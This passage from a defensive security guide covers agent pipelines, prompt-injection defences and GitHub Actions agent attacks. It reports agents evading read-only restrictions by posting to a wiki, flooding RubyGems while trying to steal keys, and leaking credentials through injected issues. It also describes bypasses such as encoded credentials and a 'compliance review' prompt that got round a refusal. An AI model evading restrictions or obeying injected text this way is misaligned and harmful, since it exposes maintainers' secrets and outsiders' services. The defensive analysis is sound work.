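Researchers have since tried to get most of this protection while letting the agent choose each step as it goes. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) limits how much text reaches the main agent. Normally an agent keeps every tool result in its input, so it rereads an injected instruction at each later step. When an undefended agent performed four-step tasks, injections succeeded 61% of the time if they arrived in the first step and 15% if they arrived in the second.

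AgentSys gives each tool call to a worker agent with its own input. Ordinary code checks the worker's answer against a fixed schema, and only the fields in the schema reach the main agent. This alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.2%. The full system, which also checks workers' further tool calls and cleans suspicious text, reduced it to 0.8%. It completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 63.5% without any defence. The main agent still reads the fields, so free-text fields remain a weakness.

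ROPE, by Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, lets the agent read everything and checks the values in its consequential tool calls. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and other trusted information. It decides which sources may supply each sensitive value, such as the recipient of an email. The trusted sources are:

- the request itself and the user's own identity
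- an authenticated source that the request names, such as a particular sender's signed email
- records that outsiders can't edit, such as a bank's log of the user's past payments

Before the agent sends data or changes something, ordinary code checks that each sensitive value appears in full in a source that the rule for that value accepts. If the group had listed the recipients in its request, the attacker's address would appear only in paper 217, and ROPE would block the email. The wording of paper 217 doesn't affect this check. Ma and colleagues tested attacks whose wording was optimised against the running defence, and these had little success.

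On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 49.6% of the time. ROPE reduced that to 0.3%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 46.7% to 36.7%. The table compares the systems' results.

| System | Measured by | Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo | 0% | 29.9% |
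| Progent | *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| SecureClaw | *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo | 0.6% | 60.8% |
| AgentSys | Wen and colleagues | AgentDojo | 0.8% | 64.4% |
| ROPE | Ma and colleagues | AgentDyn | 0.3% | 36.7% |

The choice of benchmark can affect a score more than the choice of system. Progent, which uses the request to decide which tool calls to permit, completed 61% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo but only 6.7% when Ma and colleagues ran it on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini. Most of these results also come from developers testing their own systems, so a small difference between two rows means little.

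ROPE has limits that matter for a literature pipeline. Ma and colleagues exclude attacks that only mislead the user, so ROPE doesn't address false summaries. It always allows calls that only read. Because a web address can contain stolen text, the group running the pipeline must classify web requests as sending data. ROPE's rules check where a value came from but not who may read it, so they wouldn't stop a leak through a public repository.

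The nightly job probably doesn't need any of these systems. Its analysis agent can write a script without seeing the documents, and the script doesn't need any tool that sends anything. CaMeL or ROPE would be worth using if the job had to act on values from the papers, for example to write to their authors.

### Isolating the programs

CaMeL and similar systems control tool calls, but the agent's analysis script can open files and network connections without calling a tool. So can a PDF converter compromised by a malformed file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise running generated code in a sandbox that allows only the connections it needs. They add that private data can still leak through the analysis results.

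A container is a group of processes that the operating system restricts to certain files, processes and network connections. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who compromises that kernel must usually also break the hypervisor, the software that provides the virtual hardware, to escape. Lightweight virtual machines such as Amazon's open-source Firecracker omit most of that hardware, so they start in a fraction of a second and give an attacker less to exploit.

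On GitHub's hosted service, each job has its own virtual machine, so an agent that breaks out of its container can't reach the other jobs. On a lab server, the same escape could expose the files of everyone who uses the machine. A lightweight virtual machine is therefore more worthwhile there, though giving it access to a graphics card can take extra work.

Many container escapes need no kernel flaw because the container already has too much access. A common mistake is to give it access to the control socket of Docker, a popular program for running containers. A process that can use this socket can start another container with the host's whole disk attached.

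The container should have read-only access to the pipeline's scripts, packages and input files. It needs one writable folder, which the launcher deletes after the run. A hijacked agent then can't change the code that runs the next night, or leave behind a startup file like the one in the poisoned LiteLLM release.

The launcher must treat the contents of the writable folder as untrusted. The agent could create a link there with the report's name that points to the launcher's credential file. If the launcher followed the link, it would copy the credential into the bucket. The launcher should copy only ordinary files with the expected names, and reject any that are unusually large.

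#### Cloud metadata addresses

A machine rented from a cloud provider can usually get information about itself from a metadata service at a fixed local address, most often 169.254.169.254. If the machine has a cloud role, the service also supplies temporary credentials for that role. The service may give these credentials to any process that requests them, including one in a container whose environment contains no secrets.

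The newer version of Amazon's instance metadata service requires the caller to request a session token first. This stops many attacks in which an outsider tricks a server into fetching an address, but an agent that can run commands can request the token itself. The group should block every container from reaching the service's address and give the machine's role as few permissions as possible.

The fetching step needs a similar rule because a web page can redirect it to the metadata address or to a server inside the university. The script should look up where each address leads, refuse private and local destinations, and repeat the check after every redirect. It should then connect to the exact destination it checked, since a second lookup may give a different answer.

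#### Document parsers

The PDF converter's container needs no network connection and should have time and memory limits. Each file should also get a new converter process in a new container. If one process converts all 500 files, a PDF that takes it over can alter the text of every paper that follows. With separate containers, a malicious PDF can normally falsify only its own text, which its author already controlled.

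### Limiting where data can go

Egress control blocks all outside connections except the few that a step needs. The analysis agent's container needs to contact only the proxy that adds credentials. The fetching step has to reach the open web, so it should run without a model or any unpublished data.

The group must enforce the rules outside the container, where a hijacked agent can't change them. A firewall that permits numerical addresses is simple, but large websites change their addresses often and share them with other sites, so permitting one site may admit thousands of others. A web proxy can permit sites by name instead. On encrypted connections, it can normally read only the site's name, not the page or the account, unless the group sets it up to decrypt the traffic.

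Name lookups can also leak data. To find a site's numerical address, a program sends the site's name to a name server, which may forward the request to a server run by the site's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can have the agent look up a name in that domain that begins with stolen text, and then read the text from the lookup. This works even if the firewall blocks the connection that would follow. The container should therefore have no access to outside name servers, and the proxy should look up only permitted names.

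#### Permitted sites that accept posts

A list of permitted sites doesn't prevent theft if an attacker can read what the agent sends to one of them. Code hosts, wikis and package registries all publish material from strangers, so a rule that permits GitHub permits the attacker's repository as well as the group's. A rule that permits a cloud provider's whole storage service has the same problem, because the attacker can rent a bucket there too.

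A hijacked agent can leak data even through the model provider's API. An attacker can include a working API key in a document and tell the agent to use it to upload files, which then arrive in the attacker's account. The proxy can prevent this by discarding any key in the agent's request before attaching the group's own. It should also permit only the API functions the agent needs, which probably don't include file uploads.

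An agent restricted to requests that read pages can still send out stolen data in a page's address, and some sites change their content in response to an ordinary page request. OpenAI had intended a group of its agents to read the internet but not write to it. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), the agents discovered in May that they could post to a German programming wiki. They used it as a message board and continued after its administrator began deleting their pages.

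Egress control also protects outsiders from the agent. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) report in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that on 11 and 12 May 2026, AI agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the Ruby programming language's package registry. The agents also tried to steal users' API keys, and RubyGems stopped new registrations for four days. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI has confirmed its agents were involved and says their tasks were benign.

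Kitts and colleagues worked from the public packages and couldn't see the agents' reasoning, so they don't know why the agents chose this method or whether the agents obtained any keys. The packages were fetching public information from British councils' websites. If agents can cause this much trouble while looking up public documents, even agents that haven't been hijacked may need limits.

If an agent needs packages, the group can run a mirror, which is a copy of the registry, and block the agent from uploading to it. The mirror needs its own security updates and network limits. Kitts and colleagues report that agents also used Ruby packages to exploit Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's infrastructure.

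## Running AI agents in automated workflows

The nightly job runs on a schedule, so nobody outside the group can start it. Suppose the group makes its repository public, and users open issues (public posts that report problems) about papers the pipeline missed. The group adds a second workflow in which an agent reads and labels each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account can then send text to the group's agent without waiting for the pipeline to fetch a document.

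In a public repository, an attacker can learn what the agent can do by reading the workflow file, which shows how the owner has set it up (Microsoft, 2026). The machine that runs the job may hold a repository token, cloud credentials, publishing tokens and model keys. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes GitHub Actions as a single shared trust domain, which is convenient for fixed scripts but lets an untrusted agent do damage well beyond its own task.

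### Who can start a workflow and what it receives

A workflow file names the events that start it, called triggers. The table shows who can cause each one in a public repository.

| Trigger | Who can cause it | What the job can receive |
|---|---|---|
| `schedule` | GitHub, at the set time | Any token permissions and secrets that the file grants |
| `workflow_dispatch` (manual start) | People with write access | The same |
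| `issues`, `issue_comment` | Anyone with a GitHub account | The same |
| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone, sometimes after a maintainer approves the run | By default, a read-only token and no secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone | Any token permissions and secrets that the file grants |

GitHub limits jobs started by pull requests from forks because they may run a stranger's code. A job started by an issue runs only the repository's own code, so the same limits don't apply. This was reasonable when only fixed scripts read issues, but an agent with a shell may treat an issue's text as commands.

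The workflow file also lists what the job's token may do, and a secret normally reaches a step only if the file names it. But the listed permissions can understate what the job can do. In the standard workflow for Anthropic's Claude Code action, every permission is read-only except `id-token: write`, which lets the job request an identity token. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that the action exchanges this token at Anthropic's server for a second one with write access to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

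The Claude Code action and OpenAI's Codex action check who triggered the workflow and, by default, run only if that person has write access to the repository.

### Strangers' text in a privileged prompt

In December 2025 the security company Aikido described a flaw it had found in workflows that use agents from several vendors. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* gives Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent, as the main example. The workflow put each issue's title and body into the prompt. The agent held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a repository token that could change code. It could run only four commands, but one of them edited issues. When Aikido tested a planted instruction on a private copy with test credentials, the agent wrote its Gemini key and repository token into the issue, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public.

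Google fixed the workflow within four days. Its author had already passed the issue's title and body through environment variables as a precaution. This prevents a shell from running the title as a command, but the model still reads it.

Daelman adds that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the flaw. Aikido, which sells a scanner that looks for it, didn't name the companies.

### How a build cache can carry an attack into a release

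In December 2025 the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding tool, added an agent based on the Claude Code action to sort issues. They restricted the agent's repository token but set `allowed_non_write_users: "*"`, which lets anyone start the workflow, and gave the agent a shell, file editing and web access. The agent had direct access to only one secret, an Anthropic API key. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan showed that an attacker could still use the workflow to obtain the tokens that publish Cline to its users.

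The route went through the build cache, where a workflow can save time by storing a folder, such as its installed packages, under a key. A later run that uses the same key gets the folder back. Cline made its keys from the operating system's name and a hash of the lock file, so anyone could work them out. On GitHub, any workflow can write to the cache, even if its file contains no caching instructions. A workflow started by an issue also shares the main branch's cache with the scheduled workflows. The scheduled workflow that published Cline's nightly test version loaded packages from this cache and held publishing tokens for npm and two extension stores.

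An attacker poisons the cache by storing an altered entry for a more privileged job to load, as the TanStack attacker did. Nobody can overwrite an existing entry, which used to make the attack slow. But on 20 November 2025, GitHub began deleting the least recently used entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeded 10 GB, instead of once a day. A single run could then push out a genuine entry and replace it within minutes.

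Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but the tokens used for nightly releases could publish production releases too. The two extension stores tie a token to the publisher, while npm ties it to the package, and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release.

Adnanthekhan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no response, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day and stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache. It also replaced its tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February someone used the exposed npm token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence of exposed user data.

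The nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February show signs of cache poisoning, but adnanthekhan could only presume that the intruder got in through the agent. A publishing token definitely leaked, and prompt injection was the likely cause.

The research group could make the same mistake if its nightly job loads Python packages from the cache. An issue agent with a shell in the same repository could then use the cache to plant code in that job, which can obtain the storage credential.

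### Protections that covered only one route

In April 2026 Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published "Comment and Control", an attack that worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account.

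In the first two attacks, text from a pull request or issue went into the prompt, and the agent posted its credentials in a public comment. The attack on the Anthropic action works only on repositories that give secrets to outsiders' pull requests, for instance through `pull_request_target`. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 but replied that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It updated its documentation and blocked `ps`, the command that had revealed the credentials. Guan objects that another command can read the same information from files, so an owner should allow the agent only a short list of commands. Google paid a reward for the Gemini report, but Guan doesn't describe a fix.

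Copilot was better protected. GitHub removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell, scanned its commits for secrets and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three:

- The filter cleaned only the shell's environment, and the shell could read the environment of the main program that had started it.
- The scanner looked for known key formats, and the agent had encoded the credentials.
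- The firewall permitted GitHub, which the agent needed for its work, so the agent could send the credentials out in a commit.

This attack also needed a person to assign the issue to Copilot. The instructions were in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display, so that person saw only a harmless request. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue. After Guan objected, it reopened the report, paid a reward and described the problem as an "architectural limitation" that it was exploring ways to restrict.

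Microsoft's June 2026 report describes a similar gap in the Claude Code action. The action ran shell commands in a sandbox without the secrets, but its file-reading tool ran outside it and could open `/proc/self/environ`. This Linux file lists a program's environment variables, which here included the Anthropic API key. Microsoft tested this in a lab where outsiders could start the workflow, which the default settings don't allow. The model might well have refused to print a key, and GitHub hides strings that look like one. The test prompt avoided both obstacles by asking for a shortened key as part of a "compliance review". Anthropic blocked access to such files on 5 May, six days after Microsoft reported the problem.

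Microsoft began this work after seeing injection attempts in public repositories. In one, somebody had copied a documentation project whose agent could propose changes, apparently to test an attack on the copy. The injected request led the agent to propose adding hidden code to a page. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the code would have stolen visitors' login sessions. An agent limited to proposing changes is therefore safe only if someone reviews them closely.

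### Checks that trusted the wrong thing

RyotaK, whose report also appeared in June, found a fault in the check that keeps outsiders from starting the Claude Code action. The check accepted any account whose name ended in `[bot]`, on the assumption that the repository's owner had installed that GitHub App. But anyone can create an app, and an app can open issues in any public repository without being installed there. Only one of the action's two modes also checked that a human had started it.

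Anthropic used the action in its own repositories, including the one that holds the action's code. An attacker could have obtained a token that allowed them to change that code, and the change would have reached every project that used the action. RyotaK reported the fault on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, which many projects had copied, also let anyone start the agent. The agent's token could read code but write only to issues. Someone who stole it could still edit a maintainer's request before a second, more powerful agent read it, and the second agent would treat the attacker's words as the maintainer's. Anthropic's action now ignores text edited after the trigger and no longer publishes a summary of each run by default. Closing the other ways data could leak took several rounds of fixes, from February to April.

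At the Black Hat security conference in August, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex that had a common cause. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, explains that one component marks something as safe, and a later component uses it with more authority than the first component's check covered. Meged attacked each vendor's own repository under default settings, so the vendors couldn't attribute the flaws to user carelessness.

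| Agent | What the software trusted | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A git option that passed 23 safety checks as plain text, which git then used as the location of a program to run | Patches, after which Meged found two more flaws, then new security features |
| Gemini CLI | A child process with a cleaned environment, which could still read its parent's secrets | A redesign of the agent's trust model |
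| Codex | An instruction file that the first of two runs could change and the second, more privileged run obeyed | Separate, isolated jobs |

Witts reports that the vendors have patched all these flaws. Google had given the Gemini flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

### Faults of the model and faults of the software

Each of these attacks relied on a model following instructions in a stranger's text. Claude Opus 4.5 did so every time in adnanthekhan's tests on a copy of Cline's repository. Newer models resist more often, but no vendor can remove this fault with a patch.

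The `[bot]` check and the file-reading tool outside the sandbox were ordinary programming errors, and Anthropic fixed each within a week. A group gets such fixes by updating the action, and if it has pinned the action to a commit hash, it has to change the hash. More errors probably remain, since RyotaK alone has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system.

Cline's maintainers also let anyone start an agent with shell access, and their tokens for nightly releases could publish production releases. Updating the action would not have changed either choice. It is safer to choose settings assuming that the model will follow the attacker's instructions and that the software around it has another undiscovered vulnerability.

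### Reading in one job and writing in another

Under that assumption, no job should both read strangers' text and hold the power to change anything. The group can split its issue labeller into two jobs, shown here without their individual steps:

```
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]

permissions: {}

jobs:
  read:
    permissions:
      issues: read
    # the model reads the issue and returns one label
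  write:
    needs: read
    permissions:
      issues: write
    # a fixed script checks the label and applies it
```

The line `permissions: {}` removes every permission that a job doesn't list for itself. The two jobs then work as follows:

1. The reading job gives the issue's text to the model, which has no secrets and can't write to the repository. It must answer with one label from a fixed list, such as "missing paper" or "wrong figure".
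2. The writing job starts on a fresh machine. It runs no model and installs no packages.
3. A short script in the writing job compares the answer with the list and stops if it doesn't match exactly. The script never puts the answer into a shell command.
4. The script takes the issue's number from GitHub's record of the event, so the model can't choose which issue to change.
5. The script applies the label.

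An injected instruction can still make the model choose the wrong label, which a maintainer can correct in seconds.

An ordinary script in the reading job can attach the model key to the request, as in the nightly job's summariser. If the agent needs a shell, the group should instead use the proxy that adds credentials.

GitHub has built a version of this arrangement called Agentic Workflows. The agent has no secrets, can only read through its GitHub tools, and can reach only permitted network addresses. It saves its proposed changes as files, and a separate job applies only the kinds of changes that the owner declared in advance. Before that job runs, another job checks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. This check also relies on AI, so an attacker may be able to fool it too. It's most useful for comments and code, which a script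 can't compare with a fixed list.

### Settings to check

A group that already runs an agent in a workflow can find most of the known mistakes by reading the workflow file.

| Setting | Where it appears | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| `allowed_non_write_users` | Claude Code action | Leave it out; `"*"` lets any GitHub user start the agent |
| `allow-users` | Codex action | Leave out `"*"`, for the same reason |
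| `safety-strategy` | Codex action | Keep the default, `drop-sudo`, which takes away administrator rights |
| `--allowedTools` | Claude Code action | List only the few tools the task needs, without a shell or web access |
| `show_full_output` | Claude Code action | Keep it off in a public repository, where anyone can read the log |
| `enable-github-mcp` | GitHub's AI Inference action | Keep it off if the prompt includes strangers' text |
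| `permissions` | Any workflow | Read-only for the agent's job, without `id-token: write` |
| `pull_request_target` | Any workflow | Don't use it to start an agent |
| `forks` | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Keep the default, which blocks pull requests from forks |

Daelman warns that `allowed_non_write_users: "*"` is dangerous even if the workflow doesn't put the issue's text in the prompt, because the agent may fetch the text with its own tools. Anthropic calls the setting risky in its documentation and reserves it for workflows with very limited permissions, such as labelling. RyotaK advises against using the setting at all.

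Zizmor, a free scanner for GitHub Actions workflow files, finds many of the general problems, including dangerous triggers, excessive permissions, actions that aren't pinned to a commit and release jobs that load a cache. GitHub Agentic Workflows can run Zizmor and two similar scanners when it prepares a workflow. Aikido has published rules for finding the PromptPwnd pattern with Opengrep, another free scanner. A scanner that reads only workflow files would have missed the `[bot]` fault, which was in the action's own code.

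### What the two jobs cost and what they leave open

The main drawback of using separate jobs is that the agent can no longer finish the work by itself. An agent with a shell and a write token could reproduce a reported bug, fix it and close the issue overnight. With two jobs, every new kind of change needs its own format and checking script. A code change also has to wait for a person, who should read the raw text as well as the displayed page, because GitHub hides HTML comments. For a small group with a few issues a week, labelling them by hand may be less work than maintaining the two jobs.

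Free text remains hard to check. If the agent writes replies to users, the writing job can limit their length and remove links and images, but it can't verify the advice. An attacker could get the agent to recommend a malicious package in a reply posted under the project's name.

Separating the jobs doesn't separate their caches, so a hijacked agent with a shell in the reading job may still be able to poison them. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes such an attack on OpenAI's own repository. Starting from the agent that labelled Codex's issues, an attacker could escape a sandbox, poison the cache and gain control over what OpenAI could publish as its official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month. Cline's similar flaw had been public for nine months by then.

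Reinstalling packages from a lock file after loading the cache may not remove the attacker's code. The tool probably used against Cline stores a cache entry that overwrites part of the action that copies the repository's code onto the machine. The attacker's code then runs at the end of the job, regardless of what the job installed. The group should therefore extend npm's advice against caching in release builds to any job that can obtain cloud credentials, including the nightly job. Running without the cache adds a few minutes to each run. A group that needs caching for its releases can publish from a second repository, which has its own cache, and run no agents in that repository.

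## Keeping secrets out of logs and traces

Splitting the issue labeller into two jobs limits what a hijacked agent can change, but both jobs still write logs. A key that the group has kept out of its repository and its agent's container can still end up in a log, and more people can often read the log than can access the machine that produced it.

### What one run records

The table lists the records that a run of the nightly job can leave behind, now that the group's repository is public.

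| Record | What it may contain | Who can read it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow log | Command output, error messages | Anyone | 90 days by default |
| Request log of the proxy or gateway | Request headers, costs | Its administrators | As long as they choose |
| Trace in the storage bucket | Prompts, tool arguments, command output, answers | Everyone who can read the bucket | Until someone deletes it |
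| Error dump | The failed request and the program's variables | Readers of the workflow log or an error-tracking service | As long as the log or service keeps it |
| Model provider's copy | Every prompt, including tool results | The provider | As long as its terms allow |
| Agent transcript committed to Git | The whole session | Anyone | Permanently, in the history |

A single line of output can reach most of these. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes an agent session in which the `ps` command listed a running experiment along with the command that had started it, which contained an Azure OpenAI key. The agent's software added this output to the model's input, where it stayed for every later turn, and sent the input to the provider. Printing for debugging has the same effect, and accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 non-malicious flaws in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*.

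Agents repeat secrets they have seen. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) searched 45 coding sessions by one developer and found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records from 16 sessions. Of those records, 44 were the developer's prompts, and the rest were the agent's messages and the arguments it passed to tools. Many of the matches may be false alarms, but 208 were near-certain. Those 208 came from five tokens, each appearing about 40 times on average.

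Outsiders already collect agent session logs and chat histories in bulk. *AgentLogs* (2026) gathered data on 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agents in public repositories, including session logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found 14,789 chat histories that developers had committed to 1,441 public repositories as text files.

### The LiteLLM logging fault of March 2026

Six days before the poisoned releases, LiteLLM disclosed that its gateway could write callers' keys into its logs. The fault involved guardrails, which are checks that the gateway runs on requests or answers, for example to block personal data. Administrators can write their own. LiteLLM's incident report describes how a key could get from a request to a trace:

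1. A program sends a prompt to the gateway, with its key in the `Authorization` header.
2. LiteLLM keeps the request's headers in an internal data structure, under `secret_fields.raw_headers`, for use during the call.
3. A custom guardrail checks the request. It should return a short result, but it returns the whole data structure.
4. LiteLLM prepares the guardrail's response for logging without removing the headers.
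5. LiteLLM writes the response to its spend logs, which administrators can view, and to traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Anyone with access to the trace store can read the key there.

The fault did not affect gateways whose guardrails returned only a result. LiteLLM lists the fault's duration as unknown, so an affected group has to check every log it still has. Version 1.82.3 fixed the fault, but a gateway needs at least 1.83.7 because of the database flaw of April 2026.

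Several controls could have interrupted this sequence.

| Control | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived key | 1 | The key still leaks but soon stops working |
| Guardrail that returns only a result | 3 | The header never reaches the logging code |
| Recording only named fields | 4 | LiteLLM omits the header, whatever the guardrail returns |
| Redaction by pattern before writing | 4 | Removes the key if a pattern covers it |
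| Redaction at the trace store | 5 | Cleans the traces but not the spend logs |
| Fewer readers, shorter retention | After 5 | Fewer people can find the key, and for less time |

In the split version of the nightly job, the header would have contained only the one-night pass, which is useless by morning. A program that forwards a provider's key in another header would have leaked that key, which is far more valuable than the pass.

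### Three ways to redact

The most reliable way to keep secrets out of logs and traces is to record only fields named in advance. Until version 0.28.0, a tracing library from Braintrust, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, saved the arguments of each LiteLLM call, including any keys passed as arguments. LiteLLM accepts arguments with arbitrary names, so no list of forbidden names could cover them all. According to Braintrust, the fixed version saves only parameters known to be safe. Upgrading doesn't clean old traces, and a search of those traces can miss keys passed under unusual names.

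Keys that LiteLLM read from environment variables did not leak this way, because they were never arguments, though an agent can still print them.

The drawback is that named fields can't include free text. Khan and K S built a logging system that leaves out prompts, messages, commands and tool output, then scans the remaining strings for credentials. Its logs were a fifth the size of the raw transcripts and contained no credential matches, but they can't show what an agent read or why it acted.

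If the group wants to keep free text, it has to redact by pattern, which has the same weaknesses as secret scanning. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions. A tool that replaced recognised secrets with labels still leaked 23.5% of them, about 200, because some were split up or embedded in longer strings. Every session leaked at least one, so the rate probably reflects how the researchers built the test more than how often real logs contain split or embedded credentials. Their own system, SlotGuard, also tracks fragments and later mentions of a secret, and it leaked none.

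Redacting a log doesn't affect the agent, which never reads it. Redacting the prompt also keeps secrets out of the provider's copy, but it can make the model worse at its task. When Xia and Park replaced private values with generic labels, four models completed 2.5% of 200 test tasks. SlotGuard instead substitutes fake values in the same format and restores the real ones on the local machine when a tool needs them. With SlotGuard, the models completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks.

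Redaction at the storage end happens in the trace store or in a collector, a program that receives traces from many sources and passes them on. One set of rules then covers every program, including those the group can't modify. But by then the secret has crossed the network and may remain in a queue or a backup. Any record that takes another route, as LiteLLM's spend logs did, bypasses the rules. Storage-end redaction therefore works best as a second check after one of the other methods.

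### What workflow services mask

GitHub Actions automatically redacts workflow logs. The program that runs a job replaces the stored secrets the job uses with asterisks in the output. It mostly looks for exact matches, so an altered secret can still appear in the logs.

| What the job prints | Does GitHub hide it? |
|---|---|
| `tiger-42-lamp` | Yes |
| `t i g e r - 4 2 - l a m p` | No |
| `tiger-` on one line, `42-lamp` on the next | No |
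| `dGlnZXItNDItbGFtcA==`, the same value in Base64 | Not reliably |
| A new token that the job creates from the secret | Only if the job registers it or GitHub knows its format |

GitHub advises registering every encoded or derived value with the command `::add-mask::` and warns against storing several values together as structured data such as JSON. SonarSource, which makes code scanners, says that if a workflow extracts a password from a JSON secret, GitHub no longer recognises the password as part of the secret.

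Masking also covers only secrets used within the current job, according to GitHub's *Secrets*. In the split nightly job, the launcher obtains its storage credential and the one-night pass during the run, so neither is a stored secret. The launcher should register each one for masking as soon as it receives it, in every job that handles it. LSST's *add_mask*, a small function from the LSST astronomy project, does this mainly to keep secrets out of the error reports of crashed programs.

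GitHub hides some kinds of credentials even if nobody has registered them. The list in GitHub's *Secrets reference* includes database connection strings, npm tokens and GitHub tokens, but not AWS keys or keys for model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Masking helps prevent accidental leaks, but it did not stop the malicious code in tj-actions from printing secrets to public logs. It also doesn't apply to the trace that the launcher copies to the storage bucket.

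### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry divides a trace into spans, each of which describes one operation, such as a model call, through named attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines attributes for AI applications and specifies which ones a library should record. The model's name and the number of tokens are among those it requires or recommends. System instructions, prompts, answers, tool arguments and tool results are "opt-in", meaning a library should leave them out unless the developer asks for them.

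Developers who want the content can put it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing environments, or store it elsewhere and record only a reference. Storing it separately lets the group restrict who reads the prompts without hiding the rest of the trace.

Not every tool that produces OpenTelemetry traces follows these defaults. OpenLLMetry, a popular tracing library, records prompts and answers unless the developer sets `TRACELOOP_TRACE_CONTENT` to `false`, according to Traceloop's *Prompts, Completions and Embeddings*. LiteLLM's *OpenTelemetry v1* states that its older integration has put the request and response on a span by default since version 1.81.0. LiteLLM's newer integration follows the conventions, but administrators have to turn it on. The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to a separate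 repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. A group should therefore check what a real trace contains.

Leaving out prompts and answers would not have prevented the March leak, because the header was in the guardrail's response.

### The masking fault of September 2026

Redaction code can also bring down the service it protects. LiteLLM's router, which chooses where to send each model call, retries failed calls and adds a record of each failed attempt to a list. On 24 August 2026, a developer changed one line to pass these records through an existing function that masks credentials.

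The masking function copied everything it was given. Each record contained a pointer to the list of earlier records, which had cost almost no memory since December 2023. The function followed the pointer and copied the whole list into the new record. If a record without this copy has size b, the list after n failures has size:

Sₙ = 2Sₙ₋₁ + b = (2ⁿ − 1)b

With 10 KB records, for example, 20 failures would produce a list of about 10 GB. According to LiteLLM's *v1.100.1*, all requests shared one list, so failures of unrelated requests counted towards the same total.

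The fault took down one customer's gateways between 7 and 9 September. Because the customer's model provider kept failing, the list kept growing. Redis, a database that the gateway uses, was also unreachable, so LiteLLM wrote the full list to the log with every request. One process reached 61 GB, and the operating system killed dozens of processes for lack of memory. LiteLLM had merged a fix on 3 September, but did not include it in the stable release that came out two days later.

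To fix this, each request now has its own list of only the four most recent attempts, and the records no longer include a copy of the incoming request. A size limit applied before masking would also have contained the damage. If redaction fails for any other reason, the pipeline should drop the record rather than write it unredacted, and note that a record was dropped.

### Keeping enough to investigate

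David C's advice to log the model's full input and output conflicts with all of this. If someone suspects that a hidden instruction changed a summary, the group needs to see the text the model received. Full transcripts are also useful for research. *SWE-chat* (2026) published almost 18,000 coding sessions, with two million tool calls, from developers who agreed to share them. Other researchers have used these sessions to study how agents fail.

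The group can resolve most of the conflict by keeping two stores. The first is a small log that the group keeps for years. It has named fields for the time, the model version, the settings, token counts, tool names, errors, the pipeline's code commit, and a hash of each document. The fetched files are already in the bucket, so the hash is enough to identify which version the model read, and the log doesn't need a second copy of the text. The second store holds the full traces. Jobs can add files to it but not read them. Only two group members can open the files, and the storage service records each time they do.

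OpenTelemetry's option of storing content separately fits this design, but it can store content from traces that were not kept. Many systems save space by keeping only a sample of traces. OpenTelemetry recommends that libraries pass on the content of every call, whether or not its trace is in the sample, so a group that keeps 1% of its traces could be storing all its prompts.

Full traces should expire, but for the nightly job a limit of 60 or 90 days seems more sensible than seven. In Khan and K S's data, which come from one person, the median gap was 8.8 days when one session used a file from an earlier session. If the developer had deleted traces after a week, the record of how the file was made would have been gone in more than half of these cases. If a trace supports a published result or relates to a suspected incident, the group can copy it elsewhere before it expires. Rerunning the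 job is no substitute for keeping the trace, because a model may give a different answer even with the same settings.

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. Khan and K S store a hash of the previous record in each new one, so changing a record breaks the chain from that point on. Checking 42,398 records took a third of a second. An attacker who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate the hashes, so the group should save the latest hash somewhere the pipeline can't write.

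### Publishing transcripts

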